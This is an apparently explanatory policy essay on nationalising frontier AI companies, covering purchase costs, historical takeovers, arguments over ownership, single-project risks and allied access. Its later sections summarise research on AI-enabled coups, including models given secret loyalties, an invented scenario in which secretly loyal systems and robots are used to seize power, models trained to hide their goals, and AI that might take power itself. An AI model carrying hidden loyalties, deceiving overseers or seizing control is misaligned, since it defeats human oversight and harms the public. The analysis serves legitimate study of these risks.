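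### What the companies would cost

The price depends mainly on which companies the government buys. OpenAI was worth $850 billion in mid-2026. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be worth more than $1 trillion each when they went public. It put half the value of the top seven AI companies at about $2.5 trillion, while Sanders's office puts half the value of the companies covered by his bill at $7 trillion. The two estimates must cover different companies, or different parts of them.

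For comparison, the federal government spent about $7 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year.

| What the government buys | Rough price | Share of one year's federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, at $850 billion | $0.85 trillion | 12% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, at $1 trillion each | $2 trillion | 29% |
| All of the top seven companies, on the Washington Examiner's figure | $5 trillion | 71% |
| All of the companies in Sanders's bill, on his office's figure | $14 trillion | 200% |

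The government could borrow the money and would own valuable companies in return. At an interest rate of 4.5%, borrowing $2 trillion to buy OpenAI and Anthropic would cost $90 billion a year in interest, about a tenth of the defence budget. That is a lot for a government that already borrows heavily, but it could afford the purchase if Congress thought the country's security was at stake. Buying the whole industry would be much harder.

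These prices leave out the companies' commitments to other firms. A government that bought Anthropic would also take on its computing commitments, which Mowshowitz puts at about $800 billion, or spend years negotiating out of them. To buy Google's AI business, it would first have to separate that business from the rest of Google.

A market crash would make a purchase cheaper. The government might also be tempted to lower the price itself by threatening a takeover, which can frighten investors. Courts try to prevent this in land cases by ignoring changes in value caused by the government's own project. With a technology company, it would be difficult to separate the effect of takeover fears from everything else that moves the share price.

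The government might gain control of Anthropic more cheaply if Congress took only the trust's share and the founders' share, which together control most votes but earn no income. The government would then hold most of the decision rights, while other investors kept the profits. It is hard to predict how much a court would make the government pay for these shares, since they have no market price. Buyers who want control of an ordinary company often pay about 30% more than its market value, or an extra $300 billion for a company worth $1 trillion. The other shareholders might also sue, since they bought their shares expecting the founders and an independent trust to run the company.

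### What the money would not buy

The government can buy a company but cannot force its employees to stay. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour, and California, where most of the leading laboratories are based, does not let companies stop former staff from joining a competitor.

A few researchers matter a great deal. jhallard writes that one in the top 1% may earn fifty times as much as one at the 75th percentile. Many of these top researchers already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a higher salary may not persuade them to stay. Some joined OpenAI when it was a nonprofit that offered little chance of wealth, and others left it to found Anthropic because they disagreed about safety. People who have changed jobs over principle might well do so again if the government took over.

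Paying just compensation could make it even harder to keep staff. Many employees own shares, or will receive them only if they stay for several years. Buying the company at full price would pay employees for the shares they already own just when the government most wants them to stay. The government could offer bonuses for staying, but most civil servants can't earn much more than $200,000 a year. Hiring a contractor to run the laboratory would avoid this limit, and the old management company might be the obvious choice.

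jhallard also describes quieter losses. In an invented scenario, staff whom the government has forced to retrain a model stop working late and write more memos to protect themselves, and the job takes twice as long. Then three or four senior people leave within a month, and the company has to reorganise the teams that depended on them. Meta shows that money is not always enough to rebuild such a team. It hired researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind for tens of millions of dollars each, and according to jhallard it still had not caught up with the leading laboratories.

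The scenario ends with the government in charge of a company that has fallen behind. This could happen, but the scenario assumes that employees resent the government's demands. In a war, or after an attack on the country, some might feel obliged to stay. The Manhattan Project attracted scientists who would never have joined the army in peacetime.

### Four earlier takeovers

The American government has taken control of important industries several times, and four of these cases are particularly useful for thinking about AI.

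| | Railways | Atomic bomb | Synthetic rubber | Steel mills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggered control? | Freight jams during the First World War | Fear of a German bomb, then the wish to keep the technology secret | Japan's conquest of the main rubber-growing countries | A strike call during the Korean War |
| Who ran operations? | A federal agency staffed largely by railway managers | Companies and universities, under the army and later a civilian commission | Rubber, oil and chemical companies | The existing managers |
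| Who was paid? | Owners, through a guaranteed yearly sum | Contractors, for their costs and usually a fee | Operating companies, for their costs and a fee | Nobody separately; the companies kept their income |
| How long did it last? | 26 months | Since 1942 for weapons; 1946 to 1954 for the full monopoly | About 13 years | Less than 8 weeks |
| How did it end? | Congress returned the railways | Congress let companies build reactors but kept weapons in state hands | The government sold the plants | The Supreme Court stopped it |

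By December 1917, loaded freight cars were blocking the yards around the eastern ports. The railways were competitors, and antitrust law made it risky for them to share tracks and trains. President Wilson took control under a law that Congress had passed the year before. Congress then promised each company its average operating income for the three years to June 1917, so a railway that had earned $8 million, $10 million and $12 million would receive $10 million a year. Wages and other costs rose faster than fares, and the Treasury lost more than $1 billion. (A formula based on past profits would not appeal to the owners of OpenAI, which expected to lose $14 billion in 2026.)

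Congress also required the government to return the railways no later than 21 months after the peace treaty. In 1919 the railway unions campaigned for permanent public ownership, but Congress returned the lines to their owners in March 1920.

There was no atomic industry for the government to take over when the Manhattan Project began. The government paid for and owned the plants, and hired companies to build and run many of them. DuPont built the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post contrasts this with the Genesis Mission, in which the government depends on systems that companies own.

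The full monopoly came only after the war. On 1 August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put a civilian commission in charge of all atomic research (Berger 2026, *Who should hold the keys?*). The commission owned nearly all the material that could fuel a bomb, and information about atomic weapons was secret unless the commission decided otherwise. Even Britain, a wartime partner, lost access. In August 1954 President Eisenhower signed a new law that let licensed companies build and own reactors. They still had to lease their nuclear fuel from the government until Congress changed the law in 1964, and the government has never given up its monopoly on weapons.

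In early 1942 Japan captured the countries that supplied about nine-tenths of America's natural rubber, which the army needed for tyres. The US government built some 50 plants for synthetic rubber production, and companies such as Goodyear and Standard Oil ran them and shared their patents and research. The country's output of general-purpose synthetic rubber rose from 231 tons in all of 1941 to about 70,000 tons a month in 1945. Congress wanted to be sure of the supply before it sold the plants, and the Korean War delayed the decision. The government sold most of them in 1955.

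### What the four cases can support

Each case began with a war or the fear of one. With the railways, rubber and steel, officials feared that the armed forces would run short of something they needed, and with the bomb, that an enemy would build it first. Frontier AI might raise either fear. The armed forces could come to depend on a model that a company wanted to withdraw, as the dispute with the Department of War over Claude suggested, or China could appear close to overtaking the United States.

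Officials also relied on people who already knew the work. Even in the bomb project, the most thorough takeover, companies and universities did most of the work under contract. This supports jhallard's view that a government can't easily do without a laboratory's staff, and suggests that a nationalised AI company might look much the same from the inside.

The government found it easier to give up industries that had ordinary customers. Railways and rubber plants could make money in peacetime, so private owners were willing to take them, but atomic weapons had only one lawful buyer. AI models have both ordinary customers and government ones. The government might therefore divide a nationalised company as Congress divided atomic energy in 1954, returning the commercial products to private owners and keeping the models it used for intelligence and war, though this would be hard if both relied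 on the same weights.

However, the four cases don't show how likely a takeover is, because they include only industries the government took control of and none of the strategic industries that stayed private. In the Second World War, for example, the government needed bombers as urgently as rubber. It paid for many aircraft factories but left companies such as Boeing with their owners. A historian could pick the same four examples whether the government had taken over 10 out of 100 strategic industries or 60, although a takeover would be six times as likely in the second case.

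The two world wars also produced three of the four cases, and people remember such cases partly because they were dramatic. Estimating a useful probability would require a list of all the industries that mattered to national security, including the less memorable ones, and a way to judge which of them resembled AI.

### Leung's pattern and Gibbons's warning

Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, made a more systematic comparison of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States. She calls them *strategic general purpose technologies*, which can bring great economic value and substantially affect national security. Her model follows the state, companies and researchers through three phases. A technology first emerges and shows promise, then companies commercialise it and it spreads, and finally the three groups fight over who controls it. As a technology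 matures, the state tries to stop companies and researchers from passing knowledge and skills to foreign adversaries.

Leung predicted that AI companies would face more laws and more pressure to serve national defence, and that some would sell to the state with little friction. She expected researchers to lose political influence, although staff protests were in the news at the time. She thought the state would probably use tools such as export controls.

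Much of this has happened. The June 2026 directive against Fable and Mythos was an export control, and Anthropic's competitors accepted the Department of War's terms. The prediction about researchers looks correct at Google. In 2018 staff protests persuaded the company not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage, but in 2026 it agreed to terms allowing "any lawful government purpose".

Leung forecasts more state control, which doesn't imply a change of ownership. Her cases also show that control can loosen. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export, but it lifted most of those limits in 2000, after the technology had spread widely. Still, three cases from one country are too few to establish a general law.

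The atomic bomb has influenced the debate more than any of Leung's technologies. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, and in 2025 the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that such comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. Gibbons still thinks the comparison is useful for showing the danger of giving one person so much responsibility, since an American president can order a nuclear attack alone and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model almost alone. But a model released to the public does its harm later, through people who misuse it, whereas a nuclear weapon is kept from the public and kills when somebody launches it.

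The state could keep the bomb to itself in 1946 because no business or household was using one. If it kept a leading AI model to itself, millions of people would lose a tool they use, and they could turn to a Chinese open-weight model instead. The comparison with a nuclear launch also raises doubts about nationalisation as a remedy, because if the problem is that one person decides, moving the decision from a chief executive to a president does not solve it.

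### The case for public ownership

Ackerman argues that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and that a handful of oligarchs should not hold it. He relies partly on warnings from the industry itself, such as that of Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who said in September that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. Many people suspect that such warnings are meant to attract investors. Ackerman argues that the public can't tell whether they are, because it can't see inside the laboratories.

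Ackerman also attacks a bill that Anthropic supports. By his account, it would let regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. He describes this as permission to harm up to 50 people. This reading is unfair because a company can still be liable for harm below the threshold, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same figures to define a catastrophe. But the bill is not essential to his broader argument that it is strange to let private investors decide how much risk to take with a technology that could kill everyone.

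Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that AI company executives who predict devastating effects on people's livelihoods can't then call partial nationalisation unfair.

The most serious objection to nationalisation concerns who would control AI afterwards, and it applies even if the danger is real. Public ownership would not automatically let the public see inside the laboratories. The government owned the Manhattan Project and kept it so secret that Truman knew almost nothing about the bomb while he was vice president. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026), a left-wing reply, warns that elites can keep control of state-owned technology. Somin asks Sanders's supporters whether they want Trump to run the AI industry. Somin would restrict dangerous uses, such as some kinds of surveillance, without changing who owns the industry.

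The state would also be regulating its own investment. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* warns that this would encourage the state to remove regulations. Ackerman's argument therefore supports public power over dangerous models better than it supports public ownership of the companies that make them.

### The case against it

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute expects nationalisation to replace competition with politics. Nobody knows in advance which technical approach will work, so many companies try different ones and most of them fail. Under public ownership, officials would choose which approaches to fund, and companies would put more effort into pleasing those officials. Thierer's best historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided where American airlines could fly and what they could charge. In the late 1970s President Carter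 put the economist Alfred Kahn in charge of it. Kahn concluded that the government should abolish the board because it served the airlines so faithfully, and he helped to do so.

Thierer worries even more about speech. People increasingly get their information through AI models, and a government that owned the models could influence the answers people get. He points out that the Trump administration has already used its golden share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. An official with similar power over an AI company could press it to change a chatbot's answers about an election. He also notes that the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war.

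That last example weakens his case for private ownership, because the broadcasters are private companies. The government threatened them as their regulator, just as it has pressured Anthropic without owning any of it. Private ownership gives a company its own lawyers and a reason to resist, which a government department would not have. But it protects free speech much better when the law also limits what officials can demand.

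Competition also does less to protect people who are not customers. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's answers can switch to another, but switching does not help a person who catches a disease that a terrorist designed with a chatbot's help. A company that spends an extra six months on safety may also lose its customers to one that does not. Thierer would deal with such problems through general regulation and taxes. The government would have little need to own the companies if regulators could see what they were building and stop it in time, but supporters of nationalisation doubt that regulators can do this.

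## What happens to checks on power when one project remains

Both sides of the argument over ownership assume that someone outside an AI project can restrain it. Competitors provide some of that restraint today, but a single remaining frontier project would have no competitors, whether a company or the state owned it.

### How a government can end up with one project

A government can close competing projects without banning them, most simply by taking their chips. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the president might use the Defense Production Act to reserve the necessary computing power for one project. Nobody else could then train a frontier model, even though the ownership of the other companies wouldn't change. She adds that people disagree about whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

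Suppose four companies have 2.5 million advanced chips each, and the next frontier model needs 2 million, so all four can train it. If officials give one company 7 million of the 10 million chips and leave the others with 1 million each, those three still have staff, customers and older models, but only the favoured company can build the next model. Two of the others could reach 2 million by merging, but that would also reduce the number of projects.

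A licence has the same effect if only one project can meet its terms. Suppose the government requires RAND's fifth security level for every frontier training run. Companies probably can't reach that level without help from the security agencies, so the agencies would decide who qualifies by choosing whom to help.

Officials can also encourage mergers. Barnett and Scher list what might bring companies into a national project: help with security, money, extra chips and data, less bureaucracy, patriotism and legal compulsion. Belfield's allied partnership would absorb the remaining projects once its pilot succeeded. Antitrust law normally discourages mergers on this scale, but the federal agencies that enforce it can decide not to sue.

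Secrecy would weaken competing developers more slowly. AI researchers learn from published papers and from colleagues who change jobs, and they would lose both sources if the government classified the best training methods. Barnett and Scher mention two precedents. The Invention Secrecy Act lets officials forbid an inventor to disclose an invention described in a patent application. Under the "born secret" doctrine, nuclear weapons information is secret even if a private citizen works it out alone. If a similar rule applied to AI, a start-up that rediscovered a secret method could not publish it and might not be allowed to use it.

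### One private project, with no help from the state

Market forces alone might leave a single project. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, points out that frontier AI has many features of a natural monopoly, because a model costs a great deal to train but little to provide to each additional customer. As training costs rise, fewer companies can afford to compete.

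A company might also pull ahead by using AI to do AI research. If its research then ran ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old speed. The leader could protect its position by buying more chips, sabotaging competitors, or lobbying for rules that hurt them.

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar doubt that costs alone will leave only one project. If customers would pay more than twice what it costs to build AGI, a second company can enter and still make a profit. Suppose a model costs $100 billion to build and the market is worth $250 billion. Two companies that split the market evenly would each earn $125 billion, for a profit of $25 billion. If the market is worth only $150 billion, both lose money and one will probably leave. Competition also lowers prices, so the market would have to be worth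 somewhat more than double the cost.

They take the danger of a runaway lead more seriously, but think governments could prevent it. A government could, for example, make the leader sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the *effective compute* of its best one. (Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.)

So far, leads in AI have been short. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that other companies, and eventually open models, will match Mythos, because AI capabilities have always spread quickly. Past leads are a weaker guide to the future if AI does most of the research, because the leading project would depend less on people who can leave and take their knowledge with them.

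### Should the West have a single AGI project?

Davidson and Hadshar compare one Western project with several on racing, the security of model weights and the concentration of power.

With one project, Western companies would stop racing each other, which should leave more time for safety. The gain may be modest, because regulation could also slow the race, and because competition sometimes makes AI safer. Companies look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to seem responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

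A single project could help or hurt the West in its race with China. Pooling the West's chips might lengthen its lead, and a country with a long lead has time to stop and examine a dangerous model. But China might pool its own chips in response, perhaps more efficiently. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might try to slow it down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A government that had created the project to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause.

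Davidson and Hadshar are also unsure whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to defend, and more money and government help to do so. But it would also be a more valuable target, so spies would attack it earlier and harder, and a very large project would have more employees they could bribe. Davidson and Hadshar think a single project would do more to keep model weights from terrorists than from China, which has the resources and the motive to keep trying.

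They are more confident that a single project would concentrate power, for three reasons. No competitor would have the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have little commercial reason to sell its best systems widely and cheaply, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, because the president can pay more attention to one project than to five.

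Good design could limit this. For example, many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and the law could forbid the project to lobby or buy media companies. But a monopoly would have to sell good products only as long as these policies lasted, whereas a company with competitors has to sell them to survive.

Davidson and Hadshar conclude, very tentatively, that a single project is probably worse than several. Their conclusion depends on the claims that a single project would concentrate power, that nobody has designed checks it couldn't later ignore, and that the benefits of centralising are too small to make up for this. The claim about benefits is the weakest. When they examine each effect, they find it unclear whether a single project would intensify the race with China, but in their conclusion they assume that it probably would. They also assume that the government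 could make several projects safe enough through regulation and help with security. By late 2026 the president had ordered agencies to help the industry with security, but Congress had not passed any of the three main bills on frontier AI.

The conclusion also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control, which Davidson and Hadshar put below 10%. Suppose a single project adds 3 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship and cuts the risk of an AI takeover by a quarter. If the takeover risk is 8%, the project removes only 2 points and makes the world more dangerous overall. If the takeover risk is 40%, it removes 10 points and looks well worth having. (They doubt that a single project would reduce the takeover risk much at all.)

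Barnett and Scher, who consider a takeover much more likely, reply that someone could still seize power even with several private projects. They expect AI to cause massive economic inequality even with many developers, and someone who wants power could use methods such as extortion. They accept that several projects may make a power grab less likely, but consider the net effect unclear. They also suggest that centralisation may be needed to keep the government in charge of society, since a private company with very advanced AI could threaten the state's monopoly on force.

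This reply shows that competition is not enough, as Davidson and his co-authors also say in their work on coups, but not that one project would be as safe as several. The two groups disagree more about how much competition helps and how much weight to give the other dangers.

### How AI could help someone seize power

Davidson and co-authors describe how a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country. They assume systems far more capable than today's, which would surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and would be able to control robots.

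Today a leader who wants to break the law needs other people's help, and some of them may refuse. Suppose an illegal order has to pass through 50 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. The chance that all 50 comply is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If AI systems that always obey replace 40 of them, the chance that the remaining ten comply is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. (Real people influence each other, so one refusal may produce many more, or none.)

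A company head could start by replacing engineers. In an example from *AI-Enabled Coups*, managers replace senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some staff ask for ethical limits too, but management says these would reduce productivity, so the system will carry out harmful orders that no law forbids. A head of government would instead replace civil servants and soldiers, and has a better justification, because a president commands the armed forces. Developers might train military robots to obey both the law and the president without deciding which takes priority when the two conflict.

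If the public would not accept AI that openly obeyed one person, a leader could give a model a *secret loyalty*, so that it appeared to serve its users while working for the leader. Davidson and co-authors think a company head is the person most likely to do this. The head could order the company's AI researchers to build the loyalty into the next model. That model would build it into its successor, and so on until a descendant controlled an army's drones. A head of government would need help from inside a developer, which would be easier to get if the state ran the project. Researchers have already trained models to hide their goals, but in 2025 Davidson and co-authors considered this deception basic and easy to discover.

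A few people might keep the best AI to themselves. A company head could demand unrestricted access to a new model, citing productivity, and use it to design weapons or break into military systems. A head of government could demand the same access, citing national security, and use the model to win elections, find gaps in the constitution and choose opponents to prosecute. This could end in an *executive coup*, in which an elected leader removes the checks on the office one by one, often by legal means.

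Exclusive access is the part of the mechanism closest to present practice. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations. Exclusive access is dangerous only until someone else catches up. But according to the post on Mythos, once a capability spreads, a smaller group can use it to disrupt a country's digital infrastructure at a critical moment.

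The head of an AI company has no army, and the state can monitor the company and send police to its data centres. A head of government has an army but has to deal with a legislature, courts and elections. The government may also need the cooperation of an AI company, which can refuse, as Anthropic did for two military uses. While company and government remain separate, each can obstruct the other. A single project under state control puts the best AI and the army under the same government.

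Having only one frontier AI project might not be safe even for the president. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, the US government centralises frontier AI in 2030 under an official called Nathan Reeves. Reeves replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them put secret loyalties into every later model. When the president escalates a foreign conflict, Reeves orders the army's robots to surround the White House. The military had tested the systems, but nobody outside the project knew enough to find the loyalty. With several equally advanced projects, one could have audited another's models, and the army could have bought from more than one supplier.

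Anyone who used AI to seize power would also take a large risk. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that such a person would have to trust the AI completely, because the people who might have kept it under control would be gone. If the AI had goals of its own, it could easily take power for itself. This risk might deter a careful leader, but it makes an attempt worse for everybody else if the leader is careless.

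### The argument for a state-led project

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives a reason to prefer the state as the builder. The first project to build AGI would decide whose instructions the AGI follows, most obviously those of the project's own governing board. If the AGI then improved itself very quickly, the project might become so much stronger than everyone else that it was a world government in practice. Forethought can't rule this out, and asks who should run the project if it happens.

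The paper favors government control of the one remaining project because democratic government is the best way anyone has tried of controlling political power. Nobody has designed or tested corporate governance for that purpose. An AGI that obeyed the company's chief executive would probably make that person an autocrat. If it obeyed the board, the chief executive might outwit the directors, collude with them or ignore them. Even if everyone followed the company's rules, its largest shareholders would hold the power.

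The OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023 supports the worry that boards may be unable to check a company's leaders. Anthropic's structure is more elaborate, but it would still leave five trustees and seven founders, none of them elected by the public, in control of what could become a world government.

Forethought also expects a government to take over a private project once the project looks powerful enough, and thinks planning a state-led project would be better than improvising one. It wants several democracies to share control of the project under a temporary agreement, which they would renegotiate after a fixed number of years. It holds these views weakly, as implications of one scenario that leave out many other considerations.

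Forethought partly acknowledges a problem with the argument. It considers a private company the least likely kind of project to become a world government, because the company's own government can stop it. Nobody in the country has that power over a project the government runs itself. Suppose a private project has a 5% chance of becoming a world government, and 80% of such governments would be autocratic. The risk of autocracy is 4%. If a state-led project has a 20% chance of becoming one and only 30% would be autocratic, the risk is 6%. In this invented example, the state-led project is more dangerous even though it is much better governed. Sharing control among several countries could reverse the result, so the argument supports Forethought's multinational design much more strongly than it supports a project run by the US government alone.

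### Seven safety features and a hostile president

Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the United States has centralised AGI development, without taking a position on whether it should, and proposes seven features to make the project safer. She focuses mostly on accidents and misuse, and leaves the concentration of power outside her paper's scope. It is still worth asking how well those features would work if a president wanted to use the project to keep power.

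| Feature | What she proposes | How it would hold up |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and dissent | Regular reports on dangerous capabilities, an emergency channel to the president, anonymous objections and protection for whistleblowers | Poorly; officials could revoke a whistleblower's security clearance |
| Pauses | Any technical employee can halt a training run, with senior approval for longer halts; the president can order one too | For a few hours, while people still work there |
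| Board | Civilian experts approve large training runs and new internal uses | Depends on the voting rule and the Senate |
| Audit and risk monitoring | A special inspector general, and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe | Poorly; the president could dismiss the inspector general |
| Intelligence and crisis planning | An office that tracks foreign progress and plans for crises, including a coup by insiders | Poorly, if the president leads the coup |
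| Verification | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with AI treaties, including controls built into chips | Possibly well, if the president can't change the controls alone |
| Plan for automated research | Limits on the authority of AI researchers and on how much they may speed up the work | No better than the board that approves it |

Several of these would work better against someone like Reeves. An employee could halt the training run in which Reeves tried to insert a secret loyalty, and an emergency message could reach the president in minutes. (The existing channel for urgent intelligence cut the average delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour in its first year.) The same measures work badly against a president because most of them end with a report to the executive branch.

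The board is the most important feature, since it could refuse to let a model be trained or used. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create it and model it on two nuclear safety bodies whose members the president appoints and the Senate confirms. Nine months after she published her paper, the Supreme Court made such boards much weaker. On 29 June 2026 it ruled six to three that President Trump had lawfully fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without cause, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Congress can no longer stop the president from firing, at will, members of multi-member agencies that exercise executive power, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* explains.

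The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently in a second ruling that day, upholding its independence, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). If Congress modeled an AGI board on the Federal Reserve, the board's members would probably not get the same protection, because a board that approves training runs in a government project looks more like an ordinary executive agency than a central bank.

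A careful voting rule could preserve some of the board's power. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a supermajority to approve each major step. Suppose the board has five seats and the law requires four votes, even when seats are vacant. A president who fires two objectors has three willing members left, and needs the Senate to confirm at least one more before training can legally continue. If the law counted only the members in office, those three votes would be enough. With four votes always required, an empty board stops the project, so firing members gains the president nothing unless the Senate confirms replacements. A president whose party controls the Senate might get them confirmed quickly, and one who was ready to break the law might continue training without them.

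The *Slaughter* ruling also makes it easier to create a single project. The FTC is one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, and its members now know that the president can fire them if they challenge a merger the White House wants. States and competitors can still sue to block such a merger.

Davidson and co-authors would add outside supervision by congressional committees, the courts and ideally allied countries. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but think some would be hard for a leader to remove alone, such as the limits a company writes into its government contracts. The dispute with Anthropic in 2026 suggests that this is too optimistic, because the Department of War could turn to other suppliers. Their stronger argument is that many leaders would seize power only if it were easy, so even a removable safeguard may prevent some attempts.

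Congress's control of funding may restrain a president better than a board can, because a president can't fire Congress. A frontier project needs huge sums every year, and Congress can refuse to provide them. This check works only if the project can't fund itself. Davidson and Hadshar suggest restricting a single project's right to earn money, and Congress could do so by requiring all the project's sales revenue to go to the Treasury.

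They also suggest a single project that does only the initial training and safety testing, and must share models close to its best with many private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. If the companies received the weights, a hostile president could stop the next delivery but could take back the models already delivered only by collecting every copy. The copies would also give foreign spies more places to steal from, so the design gives up some of the security that is a main reason for having a single project.

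## What allies and rival states do when a project changes hands

A government that takes over an AI project also takes over its dealings with other countries. An ally may have helped pay for the project's data centres, or may use its models to run a tax office, while a rival may have watched the project for years and wondered what the models were for. Both used to deal with a company that mostly wanted customers, and now deal with a government that has armed forces and a foreign policy.

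### Why an ally pays in

An ally will put money into a shared project only if it expects to keep its access long enough to justify the investment. Suppose it contributes $10 billion to a cluster and expects access worth $3 billion a year for five years. If it keeps that access for all five years, it gets $15 billion of value. If there is a one-in-ten chance each year, starting in the first, that the lead government cuts it off permanently, the expected value falls to about $11.1 billion, which is still more than the ally contributed. If the chance is one in five, the expected value is about $8.1 billion, so the ally would do better not to invest.

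A takeover can easily cause a change of that size. A company loses income when it drops a foreign customer, and the customer can usually sue. A government, by contrast, has other uses for the computing power and may answer to voters who want it kept at home. It can also change the law that made its promise binding, and an ally will find it hard to sue another state.

Private ownership does not protect allies very well either. The June 2026 directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered every foreign national, so it applied to a Japanese hospital as well as a Chinese ministry. But Anthropic wanted its foreign customers back and objected publicly. After a takeover, nobody inside the project would have a commercial reason to object.

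### Britain's twelve years outside

Britain learned in the 1940s that an ally might not keep a wartime promise. In August 1943 Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt agreed in Quebec to pool their countries' atomic work and not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. In September 1944 they agreed that full cooperation would continue after the war unless both countries agreed to end it.

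Both agreements were secret, and Congress did not know about them when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made it a crime to share atomic secrets with any foreign country. Roosevelt's staff had even misfiled the American copy of the 1944 agreement among naval papers. According to Belfield, Britain and Canada had mostly given research and some scientists to a project that the United States alone controlled, and they had no access to the bomb after the war.

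Britain still had a claim to half of the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo, which the Americans needed. In January 1948 it let the United States have the mine's whole output for two years and gave up its veto over the use of the bomb. In return it received technical information, but none about how to make weapons. This suggests that control of a scarce resource may not be enough to get an ally back into a project.

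Building its own weapons did more to restore Britain's access to American weapons information. British ministers secretly decided in January 1947 to build an atomic bomb, and Britain tested it in October 1952. In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in the megaton range. The next summer, Congress allowed the sharing of weapons information with allies that had made "substantial progress" by themselves, and the United States and Britain signed the agreement under which they still cooperate.

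The alliance survived the exclusion, and Britain helped to found NATO in 1949. But the exclusion led Britain to start its own nuclear weapons programme, the kind of spread a government wants to prevent when it centralises a dangerous technology. An ally shut out of an American AI project would have a similar reason to build its own, or to download a Chinese open-weight model that nobody can take back.

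### The F-35 and the removal of Turkey

The F-35 fighter programme, one of Belfield's precedents for an allied AI project, set out its terms of access in advance. Partner countries joined in three tiers, according to how much they paid. A country's tier affected how much technology it received, which subcontracts its companies could bid for and how early it got aircraft. Britain, the only country in the top tier, put about $2 billion into development. Italy and the Netherlands were in the middle tier, and the five countries in the bottom tier, including Canada and Turkey, paid between $100 million and $200 million each.

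Britain used its leverage before it committed to buying. In March 2006 its procurement minister, Lord Drayson, told American senators that Britain would not buy the aircraft without the technology to operate and upgrade it independently. By December Washington had given assurances that satisfied him, and Britain signed the next agreement.

Much later, Turkey tried to rely on its place in the F-35 programme. It had joined in 2002 and planned to buy 100 aircraft, and Turkish companies made more than 900 of the parts. But it also bought the S-400, a Russian air defence system, and American officials feared that Russia would learn from the system's radar how to detect the F-35. The first S-400 equipment arrived on 12 July 2019, and five days later the White House announced that Turkey could not stay in the programme. The aircraft already built for Turkey remained in the United States. The Pentagon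 expected to spend $500–600 million on replacing the Turkish suppliers, while Turkey stood to lose about $9 billion in future work.

The other partners stayed, probably because Washington had warned Turkey for two years and had given a reason that did not apply to them. A country can plan around a known condition much more easily than around a change in who runs the project, because the new leadership may want different conditions.

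Access to AI would also be easier to withdraw than access to an aircraft. A country that already has F-35s can fly them for some time without American spare parts or software updates, but it loses a model it uses over the internet as soon as the supplier closes its account.

### How much leverage do allies have?

Belfield argues that allies could make the United States include them in its project, because they hold chips, energy and talent that it needs. If it refused, they could withhold these resources and use them in a joint project of their own. Some of the resources would give allies much more leverage than others.

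| Resource | Main holders, according to Belfield | Effect of withholding it | Likely American answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and the machines that make them | Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan | Delays the next cluster, but leaves installed chips running | Threaten to withdraw military protection or American components |
| Energy | Canada, France, Scandinavia | Stops any data centre on the ally's territory at once | Build at home instead, where power is available |
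| Talent | Britain, Canada | Little, since researchers can move | Offer visas and higher pay |

Chips give allies the most leverage. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and nobody could replace it within a few years. But those machines contain American parts, including the light source, so Washington could hurt ASML in return. Taiwan's TSMC earns most of its revenue from American customers and would suffer badly if it stopped supplying them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war.

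Energy gives allies more leverage than it seems to, once a data centre has been built on their territory. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain: a host country's bargaining power grows after a foreign investor has committed money that it can't easily withdraw. A Norwegian government could only offer cheap electricity before construction, but afterwards it could threaten to switch off a machine worth billions. An American government that understood this would keep its most important training runs in the United States.

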